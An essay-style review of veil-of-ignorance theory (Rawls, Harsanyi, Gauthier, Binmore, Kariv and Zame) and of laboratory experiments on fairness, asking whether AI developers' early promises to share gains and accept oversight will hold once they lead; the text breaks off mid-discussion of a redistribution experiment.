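# Do fair principles chosen behind a veil of ignorance hold once an AI developer's own interests are at stake?

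## What the veil of ignorance is, and what it could predict

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in political philosophy in which people imagine choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it, including whether they will be rich, gifted or in the majority faith. John Rawls gave the idea its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Economists and psychologists have since built laboratory versions, in which participants pick a rule for dividing money before they learn which share will be theirs.

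Some AI developers, meaning the companies that build the most capable general AI models and the people who direct them, promised early on to share the gains of the technology or to let outsiders check and limit their work. At the time, nobody could say which company would lead or how much money there would be. Those promises resemble choices made behind a veil of ignorance, and the companies that pulled ahead now know their position. How far anyone should have relied on such promises depends partly on how well the choices people make before they know their position predict what they do once they know it.

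### The original position

Rawls asks which principles people would agree on if they met as equals to settle, once and for all, the terms on which they will live together. He calls this imagined meeting the original position. Each party tries to do as well as possible for himself and is indifferent to the interests of the others. They can't rig the rules in their own favor because none of them knows his class, social status, intelligence, strength, values, appetite for risk, or generation. They do know general facts, such as the principles of economics and the laws of human psychology.

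Rawls uses an example to explain why ignorance should make the choice fair. A man who knows he is wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, while a man who knows he is poor would most likely propose the opposite. If neither knows his wealth, neither can argue for the principle that favors him. The parties also cannot bargain, because no one can tell which terms would be worth holding out for. Because everyone has the same information and reasons in the same way, Rawls thinks we can treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random.

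The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts the veil of ignorance with the social contract of the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, in which the parties know everything about themselves. They start with equal political rights, but most of them, including all the women and the men without property, could rationally give up those rights to a small class of propertied men to gain the benefits of political society. Rawls attributes this injustice to what the parties know, since the powerful know that they are powerful and can exploit it.

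Rawls argued that parties behind the veil would choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all on fair terms and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls called this last requirement the difference principle. It is the best-known prioritarian principle, meaning one that gives priority to helping the worst off. For example, it allows a high salary for surgeons if the poorest end up better off as a result.

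### Rawls and Harsanyi on what people would choose

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1953, as Rawls acknowledges in a footnote, but reached a different answer. Harsanyi reasoned that if you have no idea which person you will turn out to be, you should treat every position as equally likely and pick the arrangement with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how well a life goes for the person living it. That arrangement has the highest average utility and, for a fixed number of people, the largest total. Harsanyi's chooser therefore chooses a maximization principle, a rule that produces the largest total regardless of who receives it.

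Suppose four people must choose between two rules, and none of them knows which payment will be hers.

| Rule | Payments | Average | Lowest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 40 | 85 | 40 |
| B | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the payments stand for utility, Harsanyi's chooser takes rule A, which offers a three in four chance of 100 and a one in four chance of 40. Rule A has the higher expected payment as long as the chance of landing in the bottom place is below two in three. If the payments are money, an extra unit usually matters less to someone who already has plenty. Even so, a chooser whose satisfaction grows only with the logarithm of her income would value rule A as highly as a certain payment of about 79.5, and she would have to be much more cautious to prefer 60.

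A chooser who protects the worst off takes rule B. Rawls's most discussed argument for doing so uses a decision rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. He did not think maximin was sensible in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists his three conditions for using it: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the safe option is good enough that she cares relatively little about getting more, and the other options have outcomes she could not accept. Rawls later gave the condition about probabilities a minor role and relied mainly on the other two. Whether those two hold here depends on what 40 and 60 can buy. If 60 covers food, housing and medicine and 40 does not, rule B looks prudent. If 40 already pays for a comfortable life, the maximin argument gives no reason to refuse rule A.

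Rawls, then, was not predicting that people will always vote for the highest minimum. He used maximin chiefly to defend equal liberties and fair opportunity, and gave other arguments for the difference principle. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". He also confined his principles to the basic institutions of a society. They do not cover dividing goods among particular people whom the divider knows, and he warned that our intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to designing institutions. Participants who vote for the highest average in a short experiment with small sums at stake have not faced the choice he described.

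Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that people often mistake the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi for a technical one about decision theory. Rawls leaves probabilities out because he wants to model autonomy and reciprocity among separate persons, while Harsanyi assigns equal probabilities because he wants an impersonal view that adds everyone's utility together. Experiments can show which principles people favor when they face particular numbers, but they can't settle which ideal people ought to hold.

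### A test of justification

Rawls proposed the original position to test whether principles are justified. He called it purely hypothetical and wrote that it is "not intended to explain human conduct", except that it helps show why people make the moral judgments they do and have a sense of justice (quoted in Ealy 1981, *The Justice of Rawls' Original Position*). The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anyone. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rawls never meant the agreement to create new obligations. The exercise helps people work out what their convictions about fairness already commit them to.

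So failing to comply with a principle does not refute it. If someone agrees behind the veil that rule B is fair, and then grabs 100 when the chance comes, we learn something about him, but the case for rule B is unchanged. Rawls did think one fact about behaviour would count against a conception of justice, namely that people living under institutions that satisfied it would never come to want to act on it. But that is a claim about people in a just society, so a company that drops a costly promise in an ordinary competitive market is poor evidence either way.

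A deeper reason the thought experiment yields no forecast is that it assumes compliance. Rawls writes that the parties must choose principles "in view of the consequences of everyone's complying with them", so his argument cannot show how many people would comply. The philosopher Charles Mills attacked Rawls on this ground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Mills argued that principles justified by universal compliance in an ideal society are irrelevant to an unjust and racist one where few accept or practise them. Davies, in *John Rawls and the “Veil of Ignorance”*, gives the critics' example of reparations for slavery in the United States, a question that arises only because people failed to do what justice required. Even if Mills's verdict is too harsh, as Davies partly thinks, the rate of compliance has to be measured by observing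 people.

### Choice, endorsement and compliance

When we observe people, it is easy to confuse choice, endorsement and compliance. Suppose the four people in the example vote for rule B and then draw cards, and one of them learns she would have received 100 under rule A. Her vote behind the veil was her choice. If she now says that rule B is still the fair one, she endorses it. If she could take the 100 but settles for 60, she complies with it. None of these guarantees the others. She might keep praising the rule while taking the 100, or follow it resentfully because the others are watching.

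They also call for different evidence. To measure the veil's effect on choice, an experimenter needs a second group that chooses between the same rules knowing their positions. Without that group, she can't distinguish an effect of the veil from a preference for equality that people already had. To measure endorsement, she has to ask participants again after the cards are drawn and report their answers by position. Approval of rule B is more informative from the participants who gave up 40 than from the one whose payoff rose from 40 to 60, because she would be expected to approve of a rule that benefits her.

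Compliance is the hardest to observe, because it requires someone who loses by keeping the rule and is free to break it. Many experiments never create that situation, because the experimenter counts the votes and pays everyone according to the winning rule. Such a study can show a lot about choice and perhaps something about endorsement, but it can't show compliance, because participants have no chance to break the rule.

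### How experiments imitate the veil

In an incentivised choice, the decision changes how much money participants take home. In a hypothetical choice it doesn't, so researchers can ask about stakes too large for any laboratory to pay, such as a lifetime's income, but participants can also give the answer they would like to be true of themselves. Incentives only partly close the gap between choosing a rule and complying with it. A participant who picks rule B behind the veil with real money at stake gives up a chance of more, while complying with the rule later requires her to give up a sum she knows is hers.

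The dictator game is the standard tool for observing a known sacrifice. One person, the dictator, receives a sum, say 10 dollars, and decides alone how much to give to a second person, who cannot retaliate. Someone who cares only about money keeps all 10. In a veiled version, both people name a split before a coin toss decides which of them will be the dictator. Comparing those answers with what dictators do when they know their role shows how much that knowledge matters. By itself, though, the game measures generosity, because the dictator has made no agreement to break. To study compliance, the experimenter must first let the pair agree on a split and then leave the dictator free to ignore it.

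Laboratory veils also hide much less than Rawls's. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls his veil "thick", because it removes all particular facts about persons and their society, and calls Harsanyi's "thin", because his chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances and doesn't know only which person he is. Participants in an experiment know their own values, their nationality, how they feel about gambling and often the odds. In the four-person example, a participant who knows that each place is equally likely is closer to Harsanyi's chooser than to Rawls's, so if she votes for rule A, her vote should not count heavily against Rawls.

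A partial veil also lets through some facts about the chooser's own future position. Davies gives the example of a society that is 90 percent Catholic. Someone who knew that figure, but not his own religion, could sensibly arrange for Catholics to receive more, since he would very probably be one of them. Similarly, in the payments example, if a participant is told that she has nine chances in ten of receiving 100 under rule A, her expected payment under that rule rises from 85 to 94. She is still uncertain, and in a loose sense still behind a veil, but her own interest again affects her choice.

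### Principles for AI, and promises by the people who build it

The veil entered the discussion of AI largely through *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who worked at the AI company DeepMind. Gabriel asked how to choose an AI system's values fairly when people disagree deeply about morality. Building in a single moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejects it, so he considered three fairer procedures: looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights; combining people's individual views by voting or similar methods; and asking what principles people would choose for AI if they did not know who they were or what they believed.

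Gabriel suggested that people behind the veil would probably insist that AI be safe and would rule out uses that benefit nobody. He was less confident that they would want opportunities for human control, but thought they might, both for safety and because they value their own freedom. Because they wouldn't know their own wealth, they might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of that concern would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off, which on a global scale means the poorest people in the world. These were conjectures, but Gabriel and colleagues later ran experiments on a related question, in which participants chose principles for an AI assistant.

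Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the argument from AI systems towards the organisations responsible for them. It argues that AI that helps decide who receives bail, credit or welfare has become part of the basic institutions that Rawls's principles govern, so a company's private goals cannot justify deploying it. It also argues that those who develop and deploy such systems have a duty to test them before deployment and to explain their performance in terms the public can follow.

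Gabriel's two essays cover both subjects on which developers have made promises. His distributive principles correspond to promises to share the gains of AI. Safety, human control and testing before release correspond to promises to accept oversight. Each promise to accept oversight brings an oversight burden, meaning something a developer must do or accept so that others can check or limit it, such as outside testing, disclosure, delay or binding rules. But Gabriel describes what people would choose if they did not know who they were, and the founders of an AI company worked behind a partial veil at best. They could not know whether their company would succeed, but they knew that they were its founders and that, if it did succeed, they would be among those expected to share the gains and accept oversight.

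## Why an agreement made behind the veil might or might not bind later

A company gives up little by promising to share the gains of AI before it has any. Writers on the social contract have long asked what would make someone keep such a promise once it becomes expensive. Some rely on the promiser's conscience and some on other people's power to retaliate. According to a more recent argument, a person's choice behind the veil tells us nothing we couldn't have worked out from their ordinary choices.

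### Rawls on agreements that people can keep

Rawls has his parties assume that everyone will comply with the principles they choose, but they cannot assume this of every principle. Before agreeing, they must weigh what he calls the strains of commitment, meaning how hard it would be to honour the agreement in the worst position it allows. For Rawls, people can therefore agree to fewer things than they can rationally choose. A gambler can take a risk while privately planning to do whatever it takes to recover if she loses, but someone who makes an agreement has to accept the result. She can promise in good faith only if she has reason to believe that she could bear it.

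Under rule A in the four-person example, one person gets 40 while the others get 100. If 40 means a life of hardship, Rawls would worry about that person. She would have to accept worse prospects for her whole life so that people already better off could have more, and he thinks such promises "exceed the capacity of human nature". Jeremy Waldron's *The Strains of Commitment* notes that on some readings this is the key to Rawls's case against average utilitarianism, the principle that Harsanyi's chooser adopts.

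Rule B is hardest to keep for the three people who receive 60 when they could have had 100. If 60 is enough for a decent life, they only miss out on a gain, so by Rawls's test they could keep the agreement. He gives less reason to think they would. He grants that any principle may demand a large sacrifice from someone, and that people who profit from unjust institutions may find change hard to accept. But he replies that these people will know that they "could not have maintained their position anyway". That reply doesn't apply to a party strong enough to keep its position.

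Rawls explains why people who could break a fair rule would keep it by appealing to the sense of justice, a normally effective desire to act as just principles require. He describes three steps by which people acquire it. First, children whose parents plainly love them come to love their parents. Later, people come to trust and feel friendly towards associates they see doing their part in an arrangement that everyone knows to be just. Finally, people come to want to uphold just institutions when they see that they and those they care about benefit from them. All three steps rest on reciprocity, the tendency to "answer in kind".

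Stability depends on this desire because, as Rawls admits, acting fairly is "not in general each man's best reply" to the fairness of others. A person may do better by quietly breaking a rule that everyone else keeps. Even someone with no wish to cheat may break it first, for fear that the others will. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed a sovereign powerful enough to remove both dangers. Rawls thinks that public knowledge of a shared sense of justice can also remove them, because nobody then wants to cheat or has reason to expect cheating. He doesn't trust it entirely, and says the parties would also authorise penalties. A just society would seldom use these, but it would have to rely on penalties much more if many people found that being just was not good for them.

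This theory is about citizens who have grown up under just institutions and benefited from them. Rawls calls his account of the psychology "primitive", and it doesn't show how large a temptation the sense of justice can withstand. But he describes stability as a balance of motives, so a growing temptation can upset it if the sense of justice stays the same.

### Gauthier on entering an agreement and keeping it

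David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), treated entering an agreement and complying with it as separate problems. Sacconi, Faillo and Ottone explain the distinction in *Contractarian Compliance and the 'Sense of Justice'* (2011). Before an agreement, each person asks whether it would leave her better off than having none, and assumes that everyone will carry it out. Afterwards, each person decides separately what to do, and asks whether she would gain by breaking the agreement, given what she expects the others to do.

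The one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows how much the answers can differ. Two people each act once, without knowing what the other will do, and have no later dealings. In the version below, Adam and Eve have agreed to cooperate, and each must now decide whether to keep the agreement. The payoffs, with Adam's listed first, come from *The Origins of Fair Play*, a lecture by the game theorist Ken Binmore (2007).

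| | Eve keeps it | Eve breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam keeps it** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Adam breaks it** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When Adam and Eve make the agreement, both have good reason to accept it, because each gets 2 if both keep it and 1 if neither does. When the time comes to act, Adam does better by breaking it whatever Eve does. If she keeps it, he gets 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. If she breaks it, he gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. The same is true for Eve, so both break it and each ends up with 1. If they made the agreement behind a veil, before a coin toss decided who would be Adam and who Eve, both would still have the same reason to accept it and the same reason to break it afterwards.

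The parties also can't escape the dilemma by promising to obey an authority that will punish cheats. Sacconi and colleagues point out that submitting to the authority is another agreement that each party would rather break when it is time to comply. If the dilemma describes the whole situation, the authority never acquires any power. A promise to accept oversight has the same weakness as long as whoever made it remains free to decide whether to submit.

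Gauthier argued that a person benefits from becoming someone who keeps agreements with others who do the same, because people who can tell she is trustworthy will offer her better deals. That reason weakens for someone whose intentions others can't read, or who no longer needs partners.

Binmore thinks every attempt to show that cooperation is rational in this game is mistaken. The payoffs already include everything the players care about, including generosity and guilt. If Adam would keep the agreement when he knew that Eve was keeping it, then 3 is the wrong payoff for breaking it, and he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement with Rawls is then about how many real situations have the payoffs in the table.

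A sense of justice would change the payoffs. Suppose the table shows only money, and each player would feel guilty enough about cheating an honest partner to lose the equivalent of 2. Breaking the agreement while the other keeps it is now worth 1 instead of 3, so keeping it is better. If the other breaks it, breaking it is still better, because 1 is more than 0. Each player therefore keeps the agreement if she thinks the chance that the other will do so is above one half. This conditional compliance can fail if a player is too pessimistic about the other, or if cheating brings a larger gain. If cheating paid 10, guilt equivalent to a loss of 2 would no longer prevent it.

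### Binmore's game of life and game of morals

Binmore asks which agreements would enforce themselves, rather than adding a motive to keep them. He starts from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An agreement to play an equilibrium therefore needs no outside enforcer. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players break the agreement. The game has many more equilibria when the same people play it again and again.

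Suppose Eve keeps the agreement until Adam breaks it and then never cooperates again. If each round brings a 90 percent chance of another, Adam can expect 20 in total by always keeping the agreement (2 in each of an expected ten rounds) and 12 by breaking it at once (3 in the first round and 1 in each of an expected nine more). If the chance of another round is only 20 percent, the totals are 2.5 and 3.25, and he breaks it. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Patient players who expect to go on meeting and can monitor one another can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as he could secure if the others tried to keep his payoff as low as possible. Binmore's example is the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand one another stones without written contracts because anyone suspected of cheating is shut out of the market.

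Binmore calls people's real dealings, in which they have their actual strengths and weaknesses, the game of life. This game has many equilibria, so people need a way to settle on one, just as drivers need to settle on one side of the road. He thinks fairness evolved for that purpose. When people appeal to fairness, they play what he calls the game of morals, in which they imagine themselves behind a veil of ignorance and negotiate over which equilibrium to adopt. Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi, in *The social contract in the lab*, quote him as calling the game of morals "nothing more than a coordination device".

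On this view the veil can only select among arrangements that would hold without it, which excludes any fair rule that the strong would gain by breaking. Suppose Adam and Eve can produce 100 a year together, and that Adam could secure 30 and Eve 10 if the other stopped cooperating. With enough repetition, any division that gives Adam between 30 and 90 can hold without outside enforcement. On Faillo and colleagues' account of the theory, bargainers who might turn out to be either person would choose 50 each. In Binmore's lecture, a fair division gives each person a gain over the status quo in proportion to their "social index", a weight set by their culture that reflects who holds power in it. If the status quo is 30 and 10 and the weights are equal, Adam gets 60 and Eve 40. Both this division and the equal split are within the range that can hold.

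Rawls's parties agree once and for all. In Binmore's version, as the economist Robert Sugden describes it in a comment on the lecture, anyone who dislikes her position after the veil lifts may demand that the parties start again. Binmore thinks Rawls should have taken the strains of commitment to their logical extreme and required everything about the original position to be self-policing. Rawls appeals to a natural duty to comply and Harsanyi to moral commitment, and Binmore regards both as invented enforcers. Real enforcers, such as judges and officials, are also players in the game, with interests of their own.

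Sugden doubts that people settle questions of fairness by imagining a bargain behind a veil. He argues that drivers at a crossroads let whoever arrived first go first because they expect other drivers to do the same, and that they come to see breaches as unfair without thinking about a veil. Binmore replied that Rawls and Harsanyi had noticed something real about human fairness, but he accepted that his own method was speculative. He also warns that our sense of fairness evolved for small everyday problems, not those of a nation state. Binmore's point about enforcement still holds, because Sugden's drivers also follow a rule that none of them would normally gain by breaking.

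### Dealings that happen once, and promises that prove nothing

Faillo and colleagues raise two objections to Binmore's solution. First, some dealings are close to one-time events, and the original dilemma returns in those cases. Second, even within a long relationship, a choice can resemble a one-shot game if the gain from breaking the agreement is so large that no later punishment could outweigh it.

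Their other objection, which they think more important, is that people can agree on an equilibrium without coming to expect one another to act on it. Binmore's own account of the stag hunt game shows how this can happen. If Adam and Eve both hunt a stag, each gets 4. If both chase hares, each gets 2. If only one hunts the stag, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Hunting the stag together and both chasing hares are each equilibria.

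Suppose Adam promises to hunt the stag. Binmore points out that Eve learns nothing from this, because Adam wants her to believe him whatever he plans. If she hunts the stag, his payoff rises from 0 to 4 if he keeps his promise and from 2 to 3 if he breaks it. She does better by hunting the stag only if she thinks the chance he will join her is above two thirds, and his promise gives her no reason to raise her estimate.

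Faillo and colleagues concede that the objection is somewhat weaker in an evolutionary setting, because players who adjust by trial and error don't have to predict one another. Even then, the agreement has to start them off close enough to the right equilibrium. They argue that experiments should test whether agreements create expectations of compliance. Their hypothesis, taken from Rawls's idea of a sense of justice, is that people will comply if they took part in the agreement and if it leads them to expect the others to comply too. The conformity preferences model expresses a similar idea mathematically.

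### Kariv and Zame on what the veil adds

Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, ask how a person's preferences behind the veil relate to her other preferences. They consider three kinds of choice:

- **Risk:** she chooses between gambles over her own income.
- **Sharing:** she chooses between definite distributions of income among herself and others, and knows which share is hers.
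- **Veil:** she chooses between distributions without knowing which share will be hers. If every place is equally likely, this is Harsanyi's version of the original position.

Kariv and Zame's theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, her preferences about risk and sharing completely determine her preferences behind the veil. Her preferences must be consistent, meaning that she can compare any two options, her rankings don't run in circles, and they don't jump when amounts change slightly. She must also regard no distribution as worse than one in which everybody gets nothing, which excludes very spiteful people. To exclude extreme altruists, the theorem assumes that for every distribution, there is some sum she would find at least as good if she received it and the others got nothing. The last assumption, weak independence, concerns two gambles with the same odds. If she likes every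 result of one at least as much as the matching result of the other, she must like that gamble at least as much as the other.

The proof converts each distribution into a person's "selfish equivalent", the sum for herself alone that she ranks equal to it. Her choice behind the veil then becomes a choice between gambles over such sums, and her attitude to risk determines which one she picks.

An invented example shows how this affects prediction. Ann and Ben each choose between an unequal rule, which pays one person 100 and the other 20, and an equal rule, which pays both 55. Ann cares only about her own income but dislikes risk. Her satisfaction grows with the square root of her income, so an even chance of 100 or 20 is worth about as much to her as a certain 52. Ben doesn't mind risk, but he values a distribution at his own income plus twice the lower of the two incomes.

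| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish equivalent of the unequal rule, if paid 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Selfish equivalent of the unequal rule, if paid 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Selfish equivalent of the equal rule | 55 | 165 |
| Choice behind the veil | Equal rule | Equal rule |
| Choice once certain of the 100 | Unequal rule | Equal rule |

Ann and Ben vote the same way behind the veil, so an observer who saw only their votes couldn't tell which of them would still support equality after learning they had the better position. Kariv and Zame prove the general form of Ann's case: a perfectly selfish person ranks options behind the veil exactly as she ranks gambles over her own income. Ann's vote for equality reflects only her caution about risk, which stops mattering once she knows her position. If the theorem holds, someone who knew how a person handles risk and how she shares when she knows her position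 could predict her choice behind the veil.

Some dispute the direction of this dependence. *Is the Veil of Ignorance Transparent?*, a reply that Cécile Renouard co-wrote, offers a framework in which ethical preferences behind the veil fully determine everyday preferences about risk, but in many cases of interest cannot be deduced from them. The theorem also fits real people imperfectly. In *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Kariv and Zame (2009) had participants from UCLA and Yale Law School make all three kinds of choice. Many selfish participants seemed to treat the veil like a gamble over their own income, as the theorem predicts, but a substantial number did not. Kariv and Zame suggest that these people may violate the independence assumption or may not be maximising anything consistently.

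The theorem also takes a person's preferences as given, and this limit matters more for promises. If taking part in an agreement makes her want to keep it, as Faillo and colleagues suppose, her preferences about sharing will have changed by the time she has to act, so her earlier ones may be a poor guide to what she does.

### When one party becomes much stronger

Suppose Adam and Eve agreed on 50 each when Adam could secure 30 alone and Eve 10. Adam has since grown stronger and could now secure 60 alone, while Eve could still secure only 10. On Binmore's theory the equal division can no longer hold, because Adam does better by walking away. Only divisions that give him between 60 and 90 are now self-enforcing, and the formula that splits the gain over the status quo equally gives him 75 and Eve 25. So Binmore would expect the old rule to lapse or the parties to renegotiate it, unless other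 people can still penalize Adam for walking away. With a penalty of 20, he would secure only 40 alone, and 50 each could hold again.

If Adam cares only about his own payoff, Gauthier's compliance problem leads to a similar forecast. Adam will break the agreement once he would gain more by breaking it than he would lose in reputation and future dealings. As he grows stronger, the gain tends to rise, and the loss tends to fall if he needs Eve less.

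Rawls would deny that Adam's new strength changes what he owes Eve, since "to each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice". Adam loses 10 by keeping the agreement, which does not ruin him, so he can't plead the strains of commitment. Rawls would expect him to keep it if he had acquired a strong sense of justice and knew that Eve was doing her part. Without that sense of justice, the agreement would depend on penalties, which a party that has become much stronger than everyone else may be able to escape. Faillo and colleagues hypothesize that people are more likely to keep an agreement they took part in making. If so, people who joined Adam's side later and never agreed to anything would be less likely to keep it.

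If Kariv and Zame are right, Adam will want whatever he would have wanted in his position had there never been a veil. His support for equality will end when he learns that he is ahead if he is like Ann, but will continue if he is like Ben. Anyone forecasting what he will do should look at how he has shared when he already knew that he had the advantage, and give his vote behind the veil no extra weight.

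## Experiments that compare choices with and without knowledge of one's position

Rawls and Harsanyi each worked out alone what people behind a veil would choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, doubted that one thinker could predict what a group of different people would decide, so they asked groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland to choose. Only one group chose what Rawls expected, and few chose what Harsanyi expected.

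### A floor under incomes

The students read about four principles. A group could maximise the lowest income, as the difference principle requires, or maximise the average income. It could also maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. The students discussed the choice for about 25 minutes on average and needed a unanimous secret ballot to adopt a principle. The experimenters then picked an income distribution that fitted the principle and gave each member one of its incomes at random. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters also picked the distribution at random.

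Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 78 percent chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten groups chose the highest average with no floor, and one chose to maximise the lowest income. The floor was also the most popular choice in Warsaw, under a communist government. Polish groups set it at nearly $20,000 a year on average, while North American groups set it slightly above $10,000, the experiment's notional poverty line.

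In the discussions, students worried that having no floor would lead to hunger and crime, and that too high a floor would weaken the incentive to work. One student thought a poor person living near the resort of Ocean City would want the highest possible floor, while a guest at one of its hotels would "want to do something else". That student settled on a floor with no ceiling, as most groups did.

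The student predicted that choices would change with position, but Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments could not test this because no comparison groups chose a principle after learning their incomes.

### Working under the chosen rule

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tested whether people would still like the rule once they had to live with it. In 28 further sessions, students earned their income by correcting spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Beforehand they knew only that their income would depend on some task, so they could not tell how well they would do. The group chose the principle in 18 sessions, and the experimenters imposed the floor in the other ten. After each of three rounds of work, the experimenters taxed those above the floor in proportion to their earnings and topped up those below it.

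Support for the floor hardly changed. Of 105 students, 68 ranked it first before the work began and 66 did at the end. Average satisfaction with the principle rose from 3.80 to 3.85. Among the 101 students who answered often enough to compare, 58 never changed their answer, 21 ended up more satisfied and 18 less. Students who had paid taxes were, if anything, slightly more satisfied at the end than those who had received transfers.

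Output held up too, and it rose most among low earners who had helped to choose the rule.

| Average errors corrected | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers, group chose the rule | 7.51 | 8.32 |
| Recipients, group chose the rule | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| Taxpayers, experimenters imposed the rule | 7.52 | 8.17 |
| Recipients, experimenters imposed the rule | 3.20 | 3.05 |

Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute the difference to participants having chosen the rule and then lived under it. They doubt that discussion had just made the groups friendlier, because then the difference should have appeared in the first round. The samples are small, with 38 recipients in the groups that chose and 21 in the others, but the gap in the last round is large enough that it is hard to attribute to chance.

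The taxpayers' steady approval is evidence that they endorsed the rule even though they knew it was costing them money, but it probably wasn't costing them much. On the experiment's pay scale, a floor of $11,000 a year, close to the North American average, guaranteed about $1.32 a round, while someone who corrected eight errors earned $7. If one member of a group earned nothing and the other four earned $7 each, the floor cost each of the four 33 cents. Groups with several recipients paid more, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe the taxes as sizable at times. But the experimenters collected the taxes, so a taxpayer who turned against the rule could only complain or work less, and working less would also have cut her own pay.

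### Caution about risk or concern for others

A student who votes for an income floor may care about whoever ends up poor or may fear ending up poor herself, and an ordinary veil experiment can't distinguish these motives. *Biases in choices about fairness* gives the example of a society in which 2 percent of people live in poverty. Behind the veil, each person also has a 2 percent chance of being poor, so someone who dislikes the inequality and someone who dislikes the risk both have reason to object. In Kariv and Zame's terms, the dispute is over how many people who vote for equality behind a veil are selfish and protecting themselves against ending up poor.

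In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) separated the two motives by removing the other person. The working paper of the same title, Hörisch (2008), gives the details. Students in Mannheim divided 12 units of money between two positions, and each unit moved from the dictator's position to the receiver's lost half its value. Moving nothing left 12 units for the dictator's position and 0 for the receiver's, while moving eight gave each position 4, the only equal split.

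Some students played an ordinary dictator game in which they knew they were the dictator. Others chose behind a veil, with an even chance of ending up in either position and another student taking the other one. Everyone also played a version with the same even chance and the same loss on transfers, but with nobody in the other position, so nobody received the money assigned to it. A student who moved units in that version could only be insuring herself, and the insurance was expensive, since moving eight units cut her expected payment from 6 to 4. Without the loss, anyone who disliked risk at all would have chosen an equal split, and the experiment could not have shown whether concern for the other student led anyone to move more.

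| Average units moved to the receiver's position | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, role known | 0.76 | 2.37 | 1.61 |
| Risk only, nobody else affected | 2.72 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| Veil, another student affected | 2.81 | 5.00 | 3.48 |

Students moved more than twice as much behind the veil as when they knew they were the dictator. For men, insurance seems to account for the whole increase, because on average they moved almost the same amount whether or not another student was there. Women moved significantly more when someone else would be affected. Individuals varied a good deal around these averages. Of the students who played both the veil and the risk version, 44 percent made the same choice in each, 35 percent moved more behind the veil and 21 percent moved less. Behind the veil, 14 percent chose the equal split, which is more support for Rawls's principle than in the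 group discussions but still a minority.

Men who knew they were dictators, and so had nothing to insure against, transferred about a quarter as much as men behind the veil. For women, the fraction was nearly half. These fractions are rough, because the dictator game had only 17 men and 19 women and nobody played both it and the veil version. They suggest that some of the concern for others shown behind a veil remains when people know their position, but that much of what looks like concern is people insuring themselves against a bad outcome.

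Attitudes to risk can also make choices behind a veil less equal. In *Whose impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) compared people dividing money behind a veil with outsiders who had no stake. Outsiders with a fixed payment proposed significantly more equal divisions than people behind the veil, and Aguiar and colleagues think risk preferences explain the gap. They also gave some outsiders a low, middle or high position, which the division could not affect. Those outsiders tended to favour whoever held the same position, so knowing one's position can bias a judgement even when it doesn't affect one's own payment.

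The two motives may not be fully separate. In *Human pursuance of equality hinges on mental processes of projecting oneself*, Takesue, Miyauchi and colleagues (2017) scanned people's brains while they voted on redistribution. Two regions, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the caudate nucleus, were more active when people chose equality behind a veil and when people who knew their income voted against their own interest. They infer that imagining other people's lives and imagining one's own possible futures may draw on a common process. However, those regions are active in many kinds of decision, so the scans are weak evidence about what the voters were thinking.

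### What happens when people learn their position

In an experiment at UCLA, published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2016, some students proposed a level of redistribution before they earned anything and others did so afterwards. In each of six rounds, the 86 students answered questions for four minutes. The pay for a correct answer varied at random from student to student, so even a confident student could not predict her rank. Each student proposed a share of everyone's earnings to pool and divide equally, and the experimenter applied one proposal at random. If a student had earned 12 tokens and the average was 8, pooling a quarter would leave her with 11. Students who earned more than the average therefore did best if the group pooled nothing, and those who earned less did best if it pooled everything.

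Most students who had to propose a share before knowing their earnings chose something between nothing and everything. Their median proposal was 35 percent, and fewer than one in ten wanted to pool everything. Among students who already knew their earnings, about 70 percent proposed either nothing or everything. More than 70 percent of those with above-average earnings proposed no sharing, and almost 60 percent of those below the average proposed complete equality. The average proposal shows little of this split. It was 40 percent among students who didn't know their earnings and 50 percent among those who did, which on its own could suggest that this knowledge made students slightly more generous.

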